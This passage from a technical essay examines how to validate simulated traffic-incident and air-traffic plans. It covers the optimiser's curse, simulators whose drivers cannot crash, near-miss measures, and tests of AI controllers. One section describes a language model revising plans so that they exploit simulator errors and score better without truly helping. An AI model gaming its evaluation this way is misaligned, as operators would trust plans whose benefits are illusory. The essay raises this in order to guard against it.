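Joshi, Rathi and Tew, in *An Improved Response Surface Methodology Algorithm*, measured the benefit of common random numbers in a search for better signal timings on a simulated urban network. They adjusted the green time at two junctions and ran five searches with common random numbers and five without. All five searches with them found an improvement, compared with only one of the five without. The final delay averaged 15,085 person-minutes with common random numbers and 15,597 without, a difference of about 3%.

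A shared seed, as in SimTIO, only partly matches the random inputs between runs once a plan changes the traffic. In *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain how a simulated vaccine that has no effect can still change the course of an epidemic. The program draws one extra random number for each vaccinated person to decide whether the vaccine works, so every later event receives a different number from the one it had in the baseline run.

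SUMO has the same weakness. In a 2025 thread on the sumo-user mailing list, *Question regarding the influence of the ccoolness-Parameter on SUMO (using EIDM)*, a user reported that after they changed one setting of a single vehicle, cars that had entered earlier and further ahead drove differently, although the vehicle could not have influenced them. According to the reply, many vehicles share one random-number generator, so extra draws for one vehicle change the numbers the others receive. The case involved one of SUMO's optional car-following models, but any plan that adds or removes draws could have a similar effect.

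Like Vouch's developers, Buffalo and colleagues propose tying each random number to an event. They calculate the number from the seed and a label such as "car 812, lane choice, 5:03:20 pm". According to *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), a study of disease models, matching random numbers by event always worked better than using a shared generator. The advantage was smaller when effects were large, so matching could matter a great deal for a traffic plan expected to save only 5%.

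An analyst can measure the remaining noise by simulating a sign that no drivers follow. Because the sign can't affect traffic, any difference from the baseline is noise or a programming error.

SUMO uses the random seed 23423 unless the user changes it, according to the *Randomness* page of its documentation. A script that runs the same simulation 23 times without setting new seeds therefore gets 23 identical results. The standard deviation is then zero, so a plan that did well by chance looks certain to work.

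### Fitting the runs into an incident

SimTIO gives no running times, but San Diego's live simulation needed about 5 minutes per forecast. At that speed, running a baseline and seven plans 23 times each, or 184 runs in total, would take more than 15 hours if they ran one at a time.

Running all the replications at once on many machines saves time, but SimTIO's stages must run in order. The system identifies the bottlenecks in a baseline run, draws its first actions based on them, refines those actions using their results, and then builds its pairs. Even with unlimited machines, four stages of 5 minutes take 20 minutes. In the earlier motorway example, the queue grows by 500 cars an hour, so it would grow by about 167 cars in that time. Maryland's crews clear the lanes in 33 minutes on average, so operators would receive many plans after most of the incident was over.

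A library of prepared plans avoids the wait between stages, because a control room can simulate the baseline and all the plans at the same time. San Diego's system recommended strategies that the agencies had approved in advance, according to USDOT. Digital Twin Hub describes a system in central Florida that simulates response plans in real time and ranks them for operators to choose from. With enough machines, comparing prepared plans takes about 5 minutes instead of 20, but the comparison can't include a refinement that nobody prepared.

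Common random numbers reduce the number of machines needed. If seven pairs per plan are enough instead of 23, the baseline and seven plans take 56 runs instead of 184. Staff can also drop a clearly worse plan after a few runs and use the remaining runs on the leading two. Running each plan only once, as SimTIO did in its tests, saves time, but trusting the best result from single runs is risky.

### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

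Suppose seven plans have no effect on traffic, and the simulator estimates the benefit of each with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 4%. The rule picks the plan that looks most helpful. On average, that plan will appear to improve traffic by about 5.4%.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect. Each estimate may be right on average, but choosing the highest one favours plans with lucky errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for options of equal value, given here with the result for an error of 4%:

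| Number of plans compared | Average overestimate, in standard deviations | With an error of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.4% |
| 7 | 1.35 | 5.4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2% |

Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the chosen plan's estimate is never too low on average. The proof compares the plan with the best estimate, $a$, to the plan that is truly best, $b$. The true value of $a$ can't exceed that of $b$, and the estimate for $a$ can't be below the estimate for $b$, so $a$ is overestimated by at least as much as $b$. Since nobody selected $b$ for its estimate, its overestimate is zero on average, and the average for $a$ must be zero or more.

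An acceptance rule with a 1% threshold gives little protection against choosing a useless plan. In the example, a useless plan has a 40% chance of appearing at least 1% better. With seven such plans, the chance that at least one does so is 97%, if the other conditions don't rule it out. The Bay Area rule, which required an improvement in all five pairs of runs, is stricter. A single useless plan has a 1/32 chance (about 3%) of passing it, but the chance that at least one of seven passes is still 20%.

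The bias is smaller when one plan is clearly better than the rest, because luck then rarely changes the choice. It is also smaller when the estimates share an error. If a control room compares seven plans with a single, unusually congested baseline run, all seven look better by a similar amount. Their order hardly changes, but useless plans can all pass the threshold. Repeating the baseline with several random seeds reduces that risk.

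It is unclear how much this affected SimTIO's results, because the team did not repeat runs of the same case. One clue is how much the baseline varied between the three sets of trips. The standard deviation of network delay was 0.2 to 2.3% of the mean in four cities, but 5.3% in Manhattan, which also had the largest gains. The rule selects plans by time loss on ten edges, which is probably noisier than delay averaged over a whole network.

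### Rerunning the winner on fresh seeds

To correct this, the control room simulates the winning plan and the baseline again with new seeds, and shows the operator only the new results. For the seven useless plans, the winner's average gain falls from 5.4% to zero, because the luck that helped it win does not affect the new runs.

A single rerun still has an error of 4%, so a useless plan would again have a 40% chance of showing a gain of at least 1%. With 16 fresh pairs, the error falls to 1% and the chance falls to 16%. Requiring the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above zero is safer, because a useless plan would pass only about 2.5% of the time. The reruns can all start together, so with enough machines they add one stage of about 5 minutes.

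If the winner fails and the control room keeps testing the next-best plan on fresh seeds, one will eventually pass by chance. The control room should limit the number of attempts in advance or require stronger evidence for each further attempt.

When there is no time for a rerun, operators can use Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to combine the estimate with the gain they expected beforehand. Suppose past plans improved traffic by 2% on average, with a standard deviation of 3%, and a new simulation with a standard error of 4% shows a gain of 8%. The weight on the new result is 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36, so the adjusted estimate is 2 + 0.36 × 6 ≈ 4.2%. As Ben-Haim points out, someone has to supply the prior figures. A control room would need a record of what its earlier plans achieved.

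### Errors that fresh seeds leave in place

Fresh seeds remove luck, but they don't correct a mistake in the simulator or in how it measures delay, because the mistake is the same for every seed. For instance, a lower speed limit reduces the measured time loss even if nobody arrives earlier, as in the stalled-truck example. This may have affected SimTIO's results.

Lowering a speed limit can reduce the measured time loss without making trips any faster. Suppose congestion holds cars to 30 km/h on a 500-metre street with a 50 km/h limit. The trip takes 60 seconds instead of the 36 it would take at the limit, so the time loss is 24 seconds. SimTIO can cut a limit to 70% of its original value, here 35 km/h, at which the trip would take 51.4 seconds. If cars still drive at 30 km/h, the trip still takes 60 seconds, but the time loss falls by 64%, to 8.6 seconds. Rerunning the simulation with new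 random seeds would show the same reduction.

SimTIO's rule uses time loss for the bottlenecks, the neighbouring edges and the whole network, so none of its conditions would detect this. The language-model version chose 13 plans, four of which lowered speed limits on a corridor. Smoother traffic may explain some of the benefit of those four plans, but an analyst would have to compare travel times to find out how much.

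Repeated search makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose the simulated result for each plan is off by a fixed amount, and these errors have a standard deviation of 4% across plans. Even with unlimited replications, the best of seven useless plans would look 5.4% better, since the rule now selects the plan with the largest error in its favor. With 100 plans, the best would look about 10% better. A language model that revises plans in response to simulated results can exploit these errors unintentionally, because revisions that do so score better. SimTIO restricts this search by allowing only seven simulations and listing the permitted changes. A stronger model that could write any action and test thousands would have far more opportunities to exploit the errors.

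One defence is to judge the winning plan by a measure the search didn't use, such as travel time when the search used time loss. Another is to rerun the plan under different assumptions, for example with 5% of drivers following the sign instead of 15%, or in a simulator with different rules for changing lanes. A plan that wins by exploiting one simulator's peculiarities should lose much of its advantage in another. But if both simulators wrongly assume that drivers obey a lower speed limit, both will overrate a plan that depends on it.

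### Letting an optimiser decide

SimTIO restricts the language model to suggesting refinements. A design for Italian motorways restricts it further, to translating between the operator and an optimiser. In *Automating the loop in traffic incident management on highway*, Cercola, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built this design from thousands of incident reports kept by the motorway company Autostrade per l'Italia and compared it with a version in which a language model made the decisions.

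In the optimiser version, a language model turns the description of an incident into a fixed list of features, such as the type of event and the number of vehicles. The optimiser finds the most similar situation in the past reports and works out which sequence of actions has the lowest expected cost until the incident is resolved. A language model then puts the sequence into words. The cost of an action in a given situation is

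$$c = T + \frac{p}{n}$$

where $T$ is the time the action takes, $n$ is the number of times operators took it in that situation, and $p$ is a penalty equal to the average time an action requires.

The penalty partly protects against the bias that affects the best of seven plans. Suppose actions take 12 minutes on average. One option took 10 minutes and appears 50 times in the records, so its penalised time is 10 + 12/50 = 10.24 minutes. Another took only 4 minutes but appears once, so its penalised time is 4 + 12 = 16 minutes. Without the penalty, the optimiser would choose the second option because of a single quick result. The drawback is that a good but rarely used action is penalised just as heavily.

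In the other version, GPT-4o mini chose the actions itself. It received similar past incidents and relevant passages from the company's 600-page manual. Cercola and colleagues tested both versions on 300 recorded events, made up of 100 breakdowns, 100 collisions and 100 events of less frequent types. Half of the 300 events came from the data used to build the systems.

Both versions scored well on agreement with the manual, except for breakdowns, where they sometimes recommended no action. The manual's general procedure doesn't allow for that, although some stopped cars do restart on their own. The language model had an advantage on agreement because it could read the manual, while the optimiser had only the past reports. The optimiser version's recommendations were more consistent when the team changed details that should not have affected the response.

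Consistency matters because an operator might phrase the same report in two ways, but a consistent system can still be wrong, for example if it closes the motorway for every incident. If the first language model misreads the number of injured people, the optimiser will consistently solve the wrong problem. The optimiser also learns from operators' past actions, and an action may look quick in the records only because operators used it in minor incidents. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so the gap in consistency may be narrower with current models.

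Neither version simulated any traffic, so the study can't show whether the recommended actions would have reduced delay. Cercola and colleagues suggest adding a validation step, similar to testing code before using it, to the version in which the language model decides. A traffic simulator could validate a lane closure, but not the decision to call the police.

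## Crashes and other rare harms

SimTIO's acceptance rule limits time loss and teleports, and the hypothetical Bay Area rule limits only time loss. Neither measures danger, which can grow while time loss falls. A plan might let drivers turn left across oncoming traffic whenever they find a gap, instead of making them wait for a green arrow. Time loss falls because the junction no longer needs a separate phase for left turns, but some drivers will misjudge the gaps. If the simulated drivers never do, the simulation will show the time saved but not the added danger.

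### Drivers who cannot crash

SUMO's standard car-following rule makes each driver leave room to stop. Erdmann and Wagner (2025) explain in *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model* that the rule prevents every rear-end crash under three conditions: the simulation's time step is no longer than the time gap drivers try to keep, the follower brakes no harder than the leader, and all cars start at safe speeds.

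The condition on braking is needed because the rule compares only the points where the two cars would stop. A car with much better brakes than its leader can follow closely, brake late and hit the leader before either has stopped. SUMO avoids this by having each driver assume that the car ahead brakes as hard as their own. Erdmann and Wagner call this freedom from crashes a "show-stopper" for modelling safety. SUMO has settings that make drivers misjudge gaps and speeds, but turning them into a realistic safety model would take considerable work.

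Other common driver models behave similarly. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) simulated 60 recorded sequences of one car following another. Three models that enforce a minimum distance produced no collisions, while two models without that limit produced collisions in two of the sequences. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) tested how a simulated follower responded when the car ahead braked suddenly. The follower never hit the car ahead with default settings, but 30.2% of 4,200 braking tests ended in contact once the drivers ranged from timid to aggressive. The crash rate therefore depended on which drivers the modeller chose, and nobody had matched those to real drivers.

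Lane changes matter more when a plan closes a lane and forces drivers to merge, and SUMO will probably make that merging look safer than it is. In *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024) simulated a slower car cutting in ahead of a faster one, over a wide range of speeds and distances. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the SUMO car crashed in 3.33% of cases, compared with 25.46% for a model of a human driver from a United Nations regulation. The SUMO car reacts as soon as the other car begins to change lanes, whereas a person first has to notice.

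### What a teleport can hide

Cars in SUMO can still collide because of a bug, a faulty road network or deliberately unsafe settings. According to SUMO's *Safety* page, the program registers a collision when the gap between two cars falls below a set minimum, normally 2.5 metres, even if they don't touch. It then teleports the rear car to the next road on its route, so the simulated crash doesn't block a lane or delay the cars behind it.

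By default, SUMO doesn't check for collisions inside junctions. If an encoding error gives a green light to two crossing streams of traffic, cars can drive through each other without a warning. Analysts testing signal plans should switch on the option that checks for these collisions.

Most teleports in congested simulations come from the 300-second limit on stuck cars, not from crashes. According to SUMO's documentation, the limit applies to the car at the head of a queue, and the count restarts whenever that car moves faster than 0.1 m/s. If the next road has no room, the teleported car moves invisibly along its route, at the average speed of each road it passes, until a space opens.

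SUMO's warnings include the reason for each teleport, such as "jam", "wrong lane" or "collision". A limit on the total number of teleports, like SimTIO's, would pass a plan that replaced five jams with five collisions, so the analyst should count collisions separately. A reply in *Teleporting Vehicle* (2021), a SUMO mailing list thread, gives a rule of thumb that teleports are tolerable in large simulations if they stay below 0.1% of traffic, which would allow three cars out of 3,500. Three stuck cars hardly affect a delay figure, but three collisions in an hour would be reason to reject the plan or repair the model.

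### Counting near misses

Real crashes are too rare to test a single plan. According to FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008), a junction with four crashes a year needs 25 years to accumulate 100, the number at which chance variation shrinks to about 20% either way. Analysts therefore count conflicts, which are situations where two road users will probably collide unless one of them brakes or swerves. They use surrogate safety measures to decide which encounters count and how serious they are:

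- Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s, it is 20/5 = 4 seconds.
- The deceleration needed to avoid a crash is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. Here it is 25/40, or about 0.6 m/s², which is gentle braking.
- Post-encroachment time is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a turning car clears the oncoming lane 1.2 seconds before the next car arrives there, it is 1.2 seconds.
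- Delta-V is the change in a vehicle's velocity if the conflict had ended in a crash. It indicates how severe the crash would have been.

The thresholds for road conflicts are conventions, and they differ between tools. FHWA's software, the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), normally counts a conflict when the time to collision is 1.5 seconds or less. The default in SUMO's *SSM Device* is 3 seconds. At these settings, neither tool would record a conflict between the two cars above. If the gap shrinks to 12.5 metres at the same closing speed, the time to collision is 2.5 seconds, and only SUMO will record a conflict.

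Time to collision misses many dangerous situations because it is infinite whenever the follower is no faster than the leader. For example, it is infinite when one car follows another at a distance of 5 metres and both are doing 30 m/s. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower does the same one second later, the gap shrinks to 2 metres before the follower starts to brake. The follower is then closing at 6 m/s and hits the leader a third of a second later.

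*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* reports that the follower was no faster than the leader in 51% of 745,540 recorded moments on an expressway. The paper proposes a measure that estimates what would happen if the leader braked. Under one set of assumed braking rates and reaction time, 14.3% of the moments that were safe by the 1.5-second standard would have led to a collision. Under other assumptions, the share ranged from 0.3% to 66.4%, so the measure is useful only if the analyst can defend the assumptions.

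### Simulated conflicts against recorded crashes

FHWA tested SSAM on 83 four-arm signalised junctions in British Columbia. The team built each junction in VISSIM, a commercial microscopic simulator, and ran the morning peak hour five times. It then compared the simulated conflicts with crashes recorded in insurance claims. The junctions averaged 56 simulated conflicts an hour and 38 real crashes a year.

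FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, a summary of the work, reports that the ranking by conflicts from 83 hand-built simulations had a correlation of 0.463 with the ranking by crashes, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Conflicts accounted for 41% of the variation in crashes. Average daily traffic matched crashes more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.788, and accounted for 68% of the variation. The comparison somewhat favors the traffic counts, because the simulations covered only the morning peak while the crashes happened at all hours.

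A harder test in the same study is more relevant to checking plans. The team looked for junctions with more crashes than their traffic would explain, and separately for junctions with more conflicts than it would explain. They found 20 junctions with excess crashes and 12 with excess conflicts. Only one junction was on both lists, while about three would be expected by chance. A plan and its baseline often carry much the same traffic, so an operator needs to know about differences in crash risk that traffic doesn't explain, which conflicts failed to show in this test.

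The simulation also produced very few conflicts between crossing paths, such as those of a left-turning car and an oncoming one. These made up only 0.2% of the simulated conflicts, while collisions of this type made up 20% of the real crashes. The modelling may partly explain the difference. When simulated drivers accepted gaps of 3 seconds, many cars drove through each other, so the team raised the minimum to 5 seconds or more. The plan that replaces a green arrow with turns through gaps in oncoming traffic would look harmless in such a model.

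Newer work raises doubts about using standard driver models without local data. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated five signalised junctions in Leeds. SUMO's traffic volumes passed the GEH test, which compares simulated volumes with observed ones, at all five. They then used extreme value theory, a statistical method, to extrapolate from common near misses to rare crashes. With SUMO's default driver settings, every prediction was either zero crashes or statistically invalid, and a second driver model did no better.

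Earlier studies got usable predictions after calibrating the same driver model to recorded vehicle paths at each junction. Essa's *Calibration and validation of traffic microsimulation models for safety evaluation* also reports concerns that simulators may not represent near misses realistically without rigorous calibration. A control room can't calibrate the model this way for a detour that has never operated, because there are no recordings of how cars interact on it.

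Liu and colleagues had more success with a driver model trained on over 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. Averaged over five runs, its predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval of the recorded crash rate at all five junctions. When the team pooled the runs instead, the predictions fell within the interval at three junctions. The intervals are wide, though, running from 0.21 to 2.92 for a junction with one crash a year. Guessing one crash a year at every junction would have had an average error of 0.53, slightly lower than the model's best of 0.56, although that guess benefits from hindsight.

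The model's own simulated crashes were useless for predicting real ones. The simulation produced no crashes at three junctions and the equivalent of 47,304 a year at another, compared with 2.67 in police records. Each simulated hour also took about ten hours to compute, which is far too slow for checking a plan during an incident.

### Using conflicts to compare two plans

Conflicts can help compare plans even if they can't predict the number of crashes. If a simulator produces ten times too many conflicts under every plan, the ratio between two plans is still correct. Before the validation, the U.S. Department of Transportation argued on these grounds that the measures need to rank designs correctly but don't have to match the crash count at a particular junction.

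FHWA also ran the same junctions in four simulators, which gives a rough test of the argument. The table shows the number of conflicts at two junctions in three peak hours, from one run each.

| Junction and peak hour | VISSIM | Aimsun | Paramics | TEXAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction 1, morning | 85 | 271 | 427 | 2,178 |
| Junction 1, midday | 84 | 222 | 209 | 1,359 |
| Junction 1, evening | 47 | 156 | 118 | 878 |
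| Junction 2, morning | 181 | 997 | 565 | 2,242 |
| Junction 2, midday | 215 | 1,107 | 708 | 5,173 |
| Junction 2, evening | 214 | 619 | 485 | 4,652 |

Conflict counts from the four simulators differ by a factor of up to 26 for the same hour, so a single count means very little. Yet all four rank the hours at junction 1 in the same order. At junction 2, they agree that midday has the most conflicts, but VISSIM and TEXAS show the fewest in the morning, while Aimsun and Paramics show the fewest in the evening. Comparing hours is also easier than comparing plans, because traffic volume probably explains much of the difference between hours.

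A comparison also has to include severity. When FHWA compared 11 pairs of junction designs, one design often had more conflicts while the other had more severe ones. A roundabout can have more simulated conflicts than a crossroads but fewer injuries, because cars meet at lower speeds.

For operators, simulated conflicts are more useful for flagging a risky plan than for approving one. If a plan raises the number of severe conflicts across many paired runs, someone should look at where they happen before the plan goes further. The cause might be a short merging lane or a fault in the model, since cars drove through each other in all four simulators. A fall in conflicts is weaker evidence, because the simulated drivers were already unrealistically careful.

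### Harms outside the simulation

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out that many simulation platforms are designed to analyse traffic efficiency and don't explicitly model collisions. Some of the missing harms can be modelled, but each requires data that a control room may not have.

| Harm | What an analyst can add | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary crash at the end of the queue | Drivers who notice the queue late | Sight distances, reaction times, records of secondary crashes |
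| Responder struck at the scene | A count of cars passing the crew, with their speeds | Where crews stand and for how long |
| Delayed ambulance | An ambulance with its own route, and drivers who make way | Ambulance stations, hospitals, logs of past trips |
| Detour unsuitable for a truck or its load | Roads closed to certain vehicles | Bridge heights, weight limits, rules for hazardous loads |
| Pedestrian hit at a junction | Pedestrians and their conflicts with cars | Pedestrian counts and video |

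A secondary crash often starts with a driver who sees the queue too late. For example, a driver doing 30 m/s might come round a bend 100 metres behind a queue moving at 5 m/s. After a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver has 62.5 metres left and must brake at 5 m/s², which is hard but possible. A driver who looks at a phone for 3 seconds has 25 metres left and would need to brake at 12.5 m/s², more than tyres can normally deliver. In SUMO, the default drivers are never distracted, so neither case ends in a crash.

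This also means a shorter queue isn't always safer. If a plan shortens the queue so that it ends just past a bend, drivers may see it later than they would see a longer queue that reached back onto the straight. An analyst can check where the queue ends without simulating a crash. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) goes further and proposes simulating drivers' errors explicitly. Realistic error rates are hard to find because, as Erdmann and Wagner observe, researchers can measure how a driver reacts but not what the driver perceived.

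The simulator can estimate how many cars will pass responders, but not the chance that one will hit someone. Reopening the lane beside the crew might send 1,000 cars an hour past them, which is 500 over the last half hour of the clean-up. A rule that measures only delay favours reopening the lane as early as possible. The crew's supervisor is better placed to decide how much space they need.

In a simulation with 2,400 trips, holding one ambulance up for four minutes raises the mean delay by only a tenth of a second, so someone checking only the average could miss it. An ordinary following rule also keeps the ambulance behind the car in front. *Emergency vehicle modeling*, by Bieker-Walz, Behrisch and Junghans, addresses how to simulate emergency vehicles. Once an ambulance is in the model, the control room can set a separate limit on its travel time, but it still has to know where the next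 call might come from or test several likely routes.

Trucks are the easiest case, and the check hardly needs a simulator. A simulated truck will drive under any bridge unless someone has closed that road to trucks, and a simulated tanker moves the same way whether or not its load is hazardous. An ordinary program can compare the detour with a list of height limits, weight limits and bans on hazardous loads. It will miss any restriction that isn't on the list, and the list may not include one posted last week for road works.

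Adding pedestrians takes more work. *Determination If Vissim And Ssam Could Estimate Pedestrian-Vehicle Conflicts At Signalized Intersections* used 42 hours of video from seven junctions to calibrate a simulation of conflicts between pedestrians and cars. Operators could do this in advance for junctions on a prepared detour, but not once an incident has begun.

### What 300 clean runs can rule out

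An analyst might add all of this, simulate a plan 300 times and see no failures. If each run has a chance $p$ of failing and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. With a failure rate of 1%, 300 clean runs would happen only $0.99^{300}$ = 4.9% of the time. The analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit is

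$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

(The approximation is poor for very few runs.)

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 23 | 12% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At 5 minutes a run, 300 runs take 25 hours on one machine and 3,000 take more than ten days. The Bay Area example used five runs, and a plan that fails almost half the time could still get through five runs without a failure.

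A limit of 1% is useful for failures such as a queue reaching the exit where a detour begins, but it is far too loose for crashes. Several of the Leeds junctions had about one recorded crash a year, so even a perfectly realistic simulator would have a 97% chance of producing no crashes in 300 one-hour runs. If a plan doubled the crash rate, that chance would still be 93%.

Picking the best of several plans biases this result just as it biases simulated delay. If seven plans each fail in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one completes 300 runs without a failure is about 30%, so the chosen plan needs 300 new runs.

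Above all, the limit applies only to situations drawn from the same distribution the simulator uses. If all 300 runs assume that 15% of drivers follow the sign, they can't show whether a plan fails when only 5% do. Sampling new values for that share, the demand and the clearance time in each run extends the limit to those uncertainties, provided that the ranges are realistic. If the simulated drivers cannot crash, all 300 runs will be free of crashes whatever the plan.

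## The check in air traffic control

Simulated drivers who cannot crash make a dangerous road plan look safe. Air traffic control largely avoids this problem because its rules define a failure long before two aircraft could collide. New British controllers learn that aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). If two airliners pass 4 nautical miles apart at the same height, the controller has failed even though nobody is hurt. A simulator can count such failures in ordinary runs, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a threshold, as they would for near misses on the road.

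The inputs are better known too. Radar gives each aircraft's position, its flight plan gives the route, and performance models give the speeds and climb rates its type can reach. Pilots must also follow controllers' instructions, so an analyst can normally assume that an aircraft told to turn will turn, whereas the result of a road plan can depend on whether 5% or 15% of drivers follow a sign. It is still uncertain when the aircraft will turn, how far, and how the wind will affect it afterwards.

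### Two aircraft on crossing tracks

Suppose two airliners are cruising at the same height at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. One is flying east and the other north, and each is 16 nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross. Without an instruction, they will collide in two minutes. The proposed plan turns the northbound aircraft 30° left, onto heading 330, so that it passes behind the other.

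When two aircraft at equal speed are on a collision course, turning one of them by an angle $\theta$ rotates its path relative to the other by $\theta/2$. If $R$ is the distance between them at the moment of the turn, the minimum distance is

$$d = R\,\sin\frac{\theta}{2}$$

Here $R$ is $16\sqrt{2} \approx 22.6$ miles, so $d$ is 5.9 miles and the plan passes. If the pilot takes 20 seconds to start the turn, each aircraft flies another 2.7 miles before the turn begins. $R$ then falls to 18.9 miles and $d$ to 4.9 miles, so the plan fails.

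| What happens | Minimum distance, nautical miles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0 | Fails |
| 30° turn at once | 5.9 | Passes |
| 30° turn after 20 seconds | 4.9 | Fails |
| 20° turn at once, because the pilot heard "340" | 3.9 | Fails |

The formula also assumes that the aircraft turns instantly. At a typical bank angle of 25°, an airliner at this speed needs almost half a minute to turn 30°, which lowers the two figures for the 30° turn to about 5.1 and 4.1 miles. The prompt turn now exceeds the required 5 miles by only about a tenth of a mile. A 20-knot error in the wind forecast could change the closest distance between the aircraft by up to half a mile, because an aircraft on a fixed heading drifts with the wind while one following a route corrects for it. The pilot may also refuse the simulated turn if there is a thunderstorm to the left.

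A descent allows the pilot far more delay than the turn, which allows only about 2 seconds. If the northbound aircraft descends at 1,500 feet a minute, it is 1,000 feet below the other after 40 seconds. On their original tracks, the two aircraft take 93 seconds to come within 5 miles of each other. The pilot could therefore start the descent about 50 seconds late and the plan would still pass, provided the lower level is free. Both plans pass a single simulator run in which the pilot responds promptly, so an acceptance rule should require the aircraft to stay separated over a range of delays.

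Acting earlier also helps. A turn of only 15° five minutes before the crossing gives 7.4 miles by the formula, and a 20-second delay reduces that to 6.9.

### Runs that kept separation and still failed

Carvell and colleagues work at the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider. They built BluebirdDT, a digital twin (a detailed computer model) of British airspace, and used it to give AI controllers the practical exams from NATS's five-month basic course. The exams take place in Medway, a fictional sector designed to resemble real ones. The AI controllers could practise on about 30 exercises but did not see the three 30-minute exams in advance. Instructors watched and graded each run, and a separate assessor gave the final verdict.

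Hawk, one of the two systems tested, follows a decision tree that the team wrote after interviewing experts. The other, Falcon, is an optimiser that adjusts each aircraft's waypoints and heights, looking for an efficient route that keeps aircraft apart and delivers each one to the next sector as agreed. Neither system uses a language model. Both send their instructions through software, so the exams left out radio communication.

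The table shows whether the assessor found each skill satisfactory.

| System and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In January, Hawk missed three of the heights agreed with neighbouring sectors, one by enough to affect two other sectors. The team rewrote Hawk's rules to detect conflicts earlier and give those heights more priority, and Hawk missed none in August.

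Both systems failed on safety, although the assessor noted no loss of separation in the comments on either. For Hawk, the assessor listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to *ensure* separation. Controllers on the course learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, whatever the weather and however slowly the pilot responds. The 30° turn would fail this standard, but the descent would probably meet it. A simulator check that looked only for distances below the separation minima would have passed both systems.

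A program could automate part of this judgement. After each instruction, it could copy the simulation, withhold all later instructions, delay the pilot's response and check whether the aircraft stay apart. That would catch an instruction that sends one aircraft climbing towards another and relies on a later instruction to stop it in time. It would be harder to automate the judgement behind the assessor's comment that Hawk's early plans didn't always take the bigger picture into account.

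At least seven instructors graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by machines. Their scores agreed fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed as closely about the machines as about the trainees. At that level of agreement, one instructor's grade is weak evidence by itself, which is a good reason to have a separate assessor weigh all the reports.

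The team also measured how closely BluebirdDT reproduces the flights in the training college's own simulators. The average horizontal error in the three exams was 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles, and the average vertical error was 10 to 37 feet. In the worst exam, 7.9% of aircraft were off by more than 2.5 miles or 500 feet, and the team checked those by hand. The average errors are small compared with the separation minima, but a quarter of a mile is more than the margin by which the 30° turn passed. The comparison is between two simulators, so it doesn't show how closely either matches real flights.

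### A language model steering drones

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) put a language model in control of simulated delivery drones over Frisco, Texas. They used BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. At each step, the model received a description of one drone's speed, its distance to the next waypoint and the two nearest drones ahead. The model then chose one of three actions: accelerate, hold or decelerate. It could not change a drone's heading or height.

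The model was Qwen-Math-7B, a small open model. To train it, the team wrote a set of rules for avoiding conflicts and recorded the action the rules gave in each of more than 38,000 simulated situations. They then tuned the model in two ways. In supervised tuning, it learned to copy the rules' answers. In GRPO, it produced four answers to each situation, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average for matching the rules. On new situations, the untuned model chose the same action as the rules 27% of the time. Supervised tuning raised this to 88% and GRPO to 53%.

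The simulated flights were a harder test. Each run had 25 to 30 drones. The language model steered ten of them, and the rules steered the rest. The table shows the number of near mid-air collisions per run involving the model's drones, followed by the share of those drones that finished without one, both averaged over ten runs.

| Route layout | Untuned | Supervised tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
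| A | 3.5 (12%) | 1.0 (77%) | 1.7 (57%) |
| B | 3.4 (20%) | 1.9 (62%) | 3.0 (27%) |
| C | 4.0 (5%) | 1.9 (52%) | 2.3 (42%) |

Supervised tuning gave the best overall results in all three layouts, but between 23% and 48% of its drones had a near collision. Near collisions can be this common despite an accuracy of 88% because a drone makes many decisions on one flight, and a wrong one changes the situation in which it makes the next. GRPO did better on one measure, near collisions between two of the model's own drones in layout C (0.6 per run against 0.8), but with ten runs that difference could easily be due to chance.

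The study has no run in which the rules steered every drone. The model learned from those rules, so the results don't show how many near collisions came from the model copying them badly and how many from the rules themselves. Sharifi and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. They also don't state how close two drones had to be to count as a near collision, so the results can't be compared with a fixed minimum distance.

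Speed was another limit. The untuned model took about 0.2 seconds per drone, so ten drones would take about 2 seconds, during which the fastest type can fly 90 metres. Current models would probably choose better actions than a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, but larger models tend to be slower.

### Radio calls that sound right

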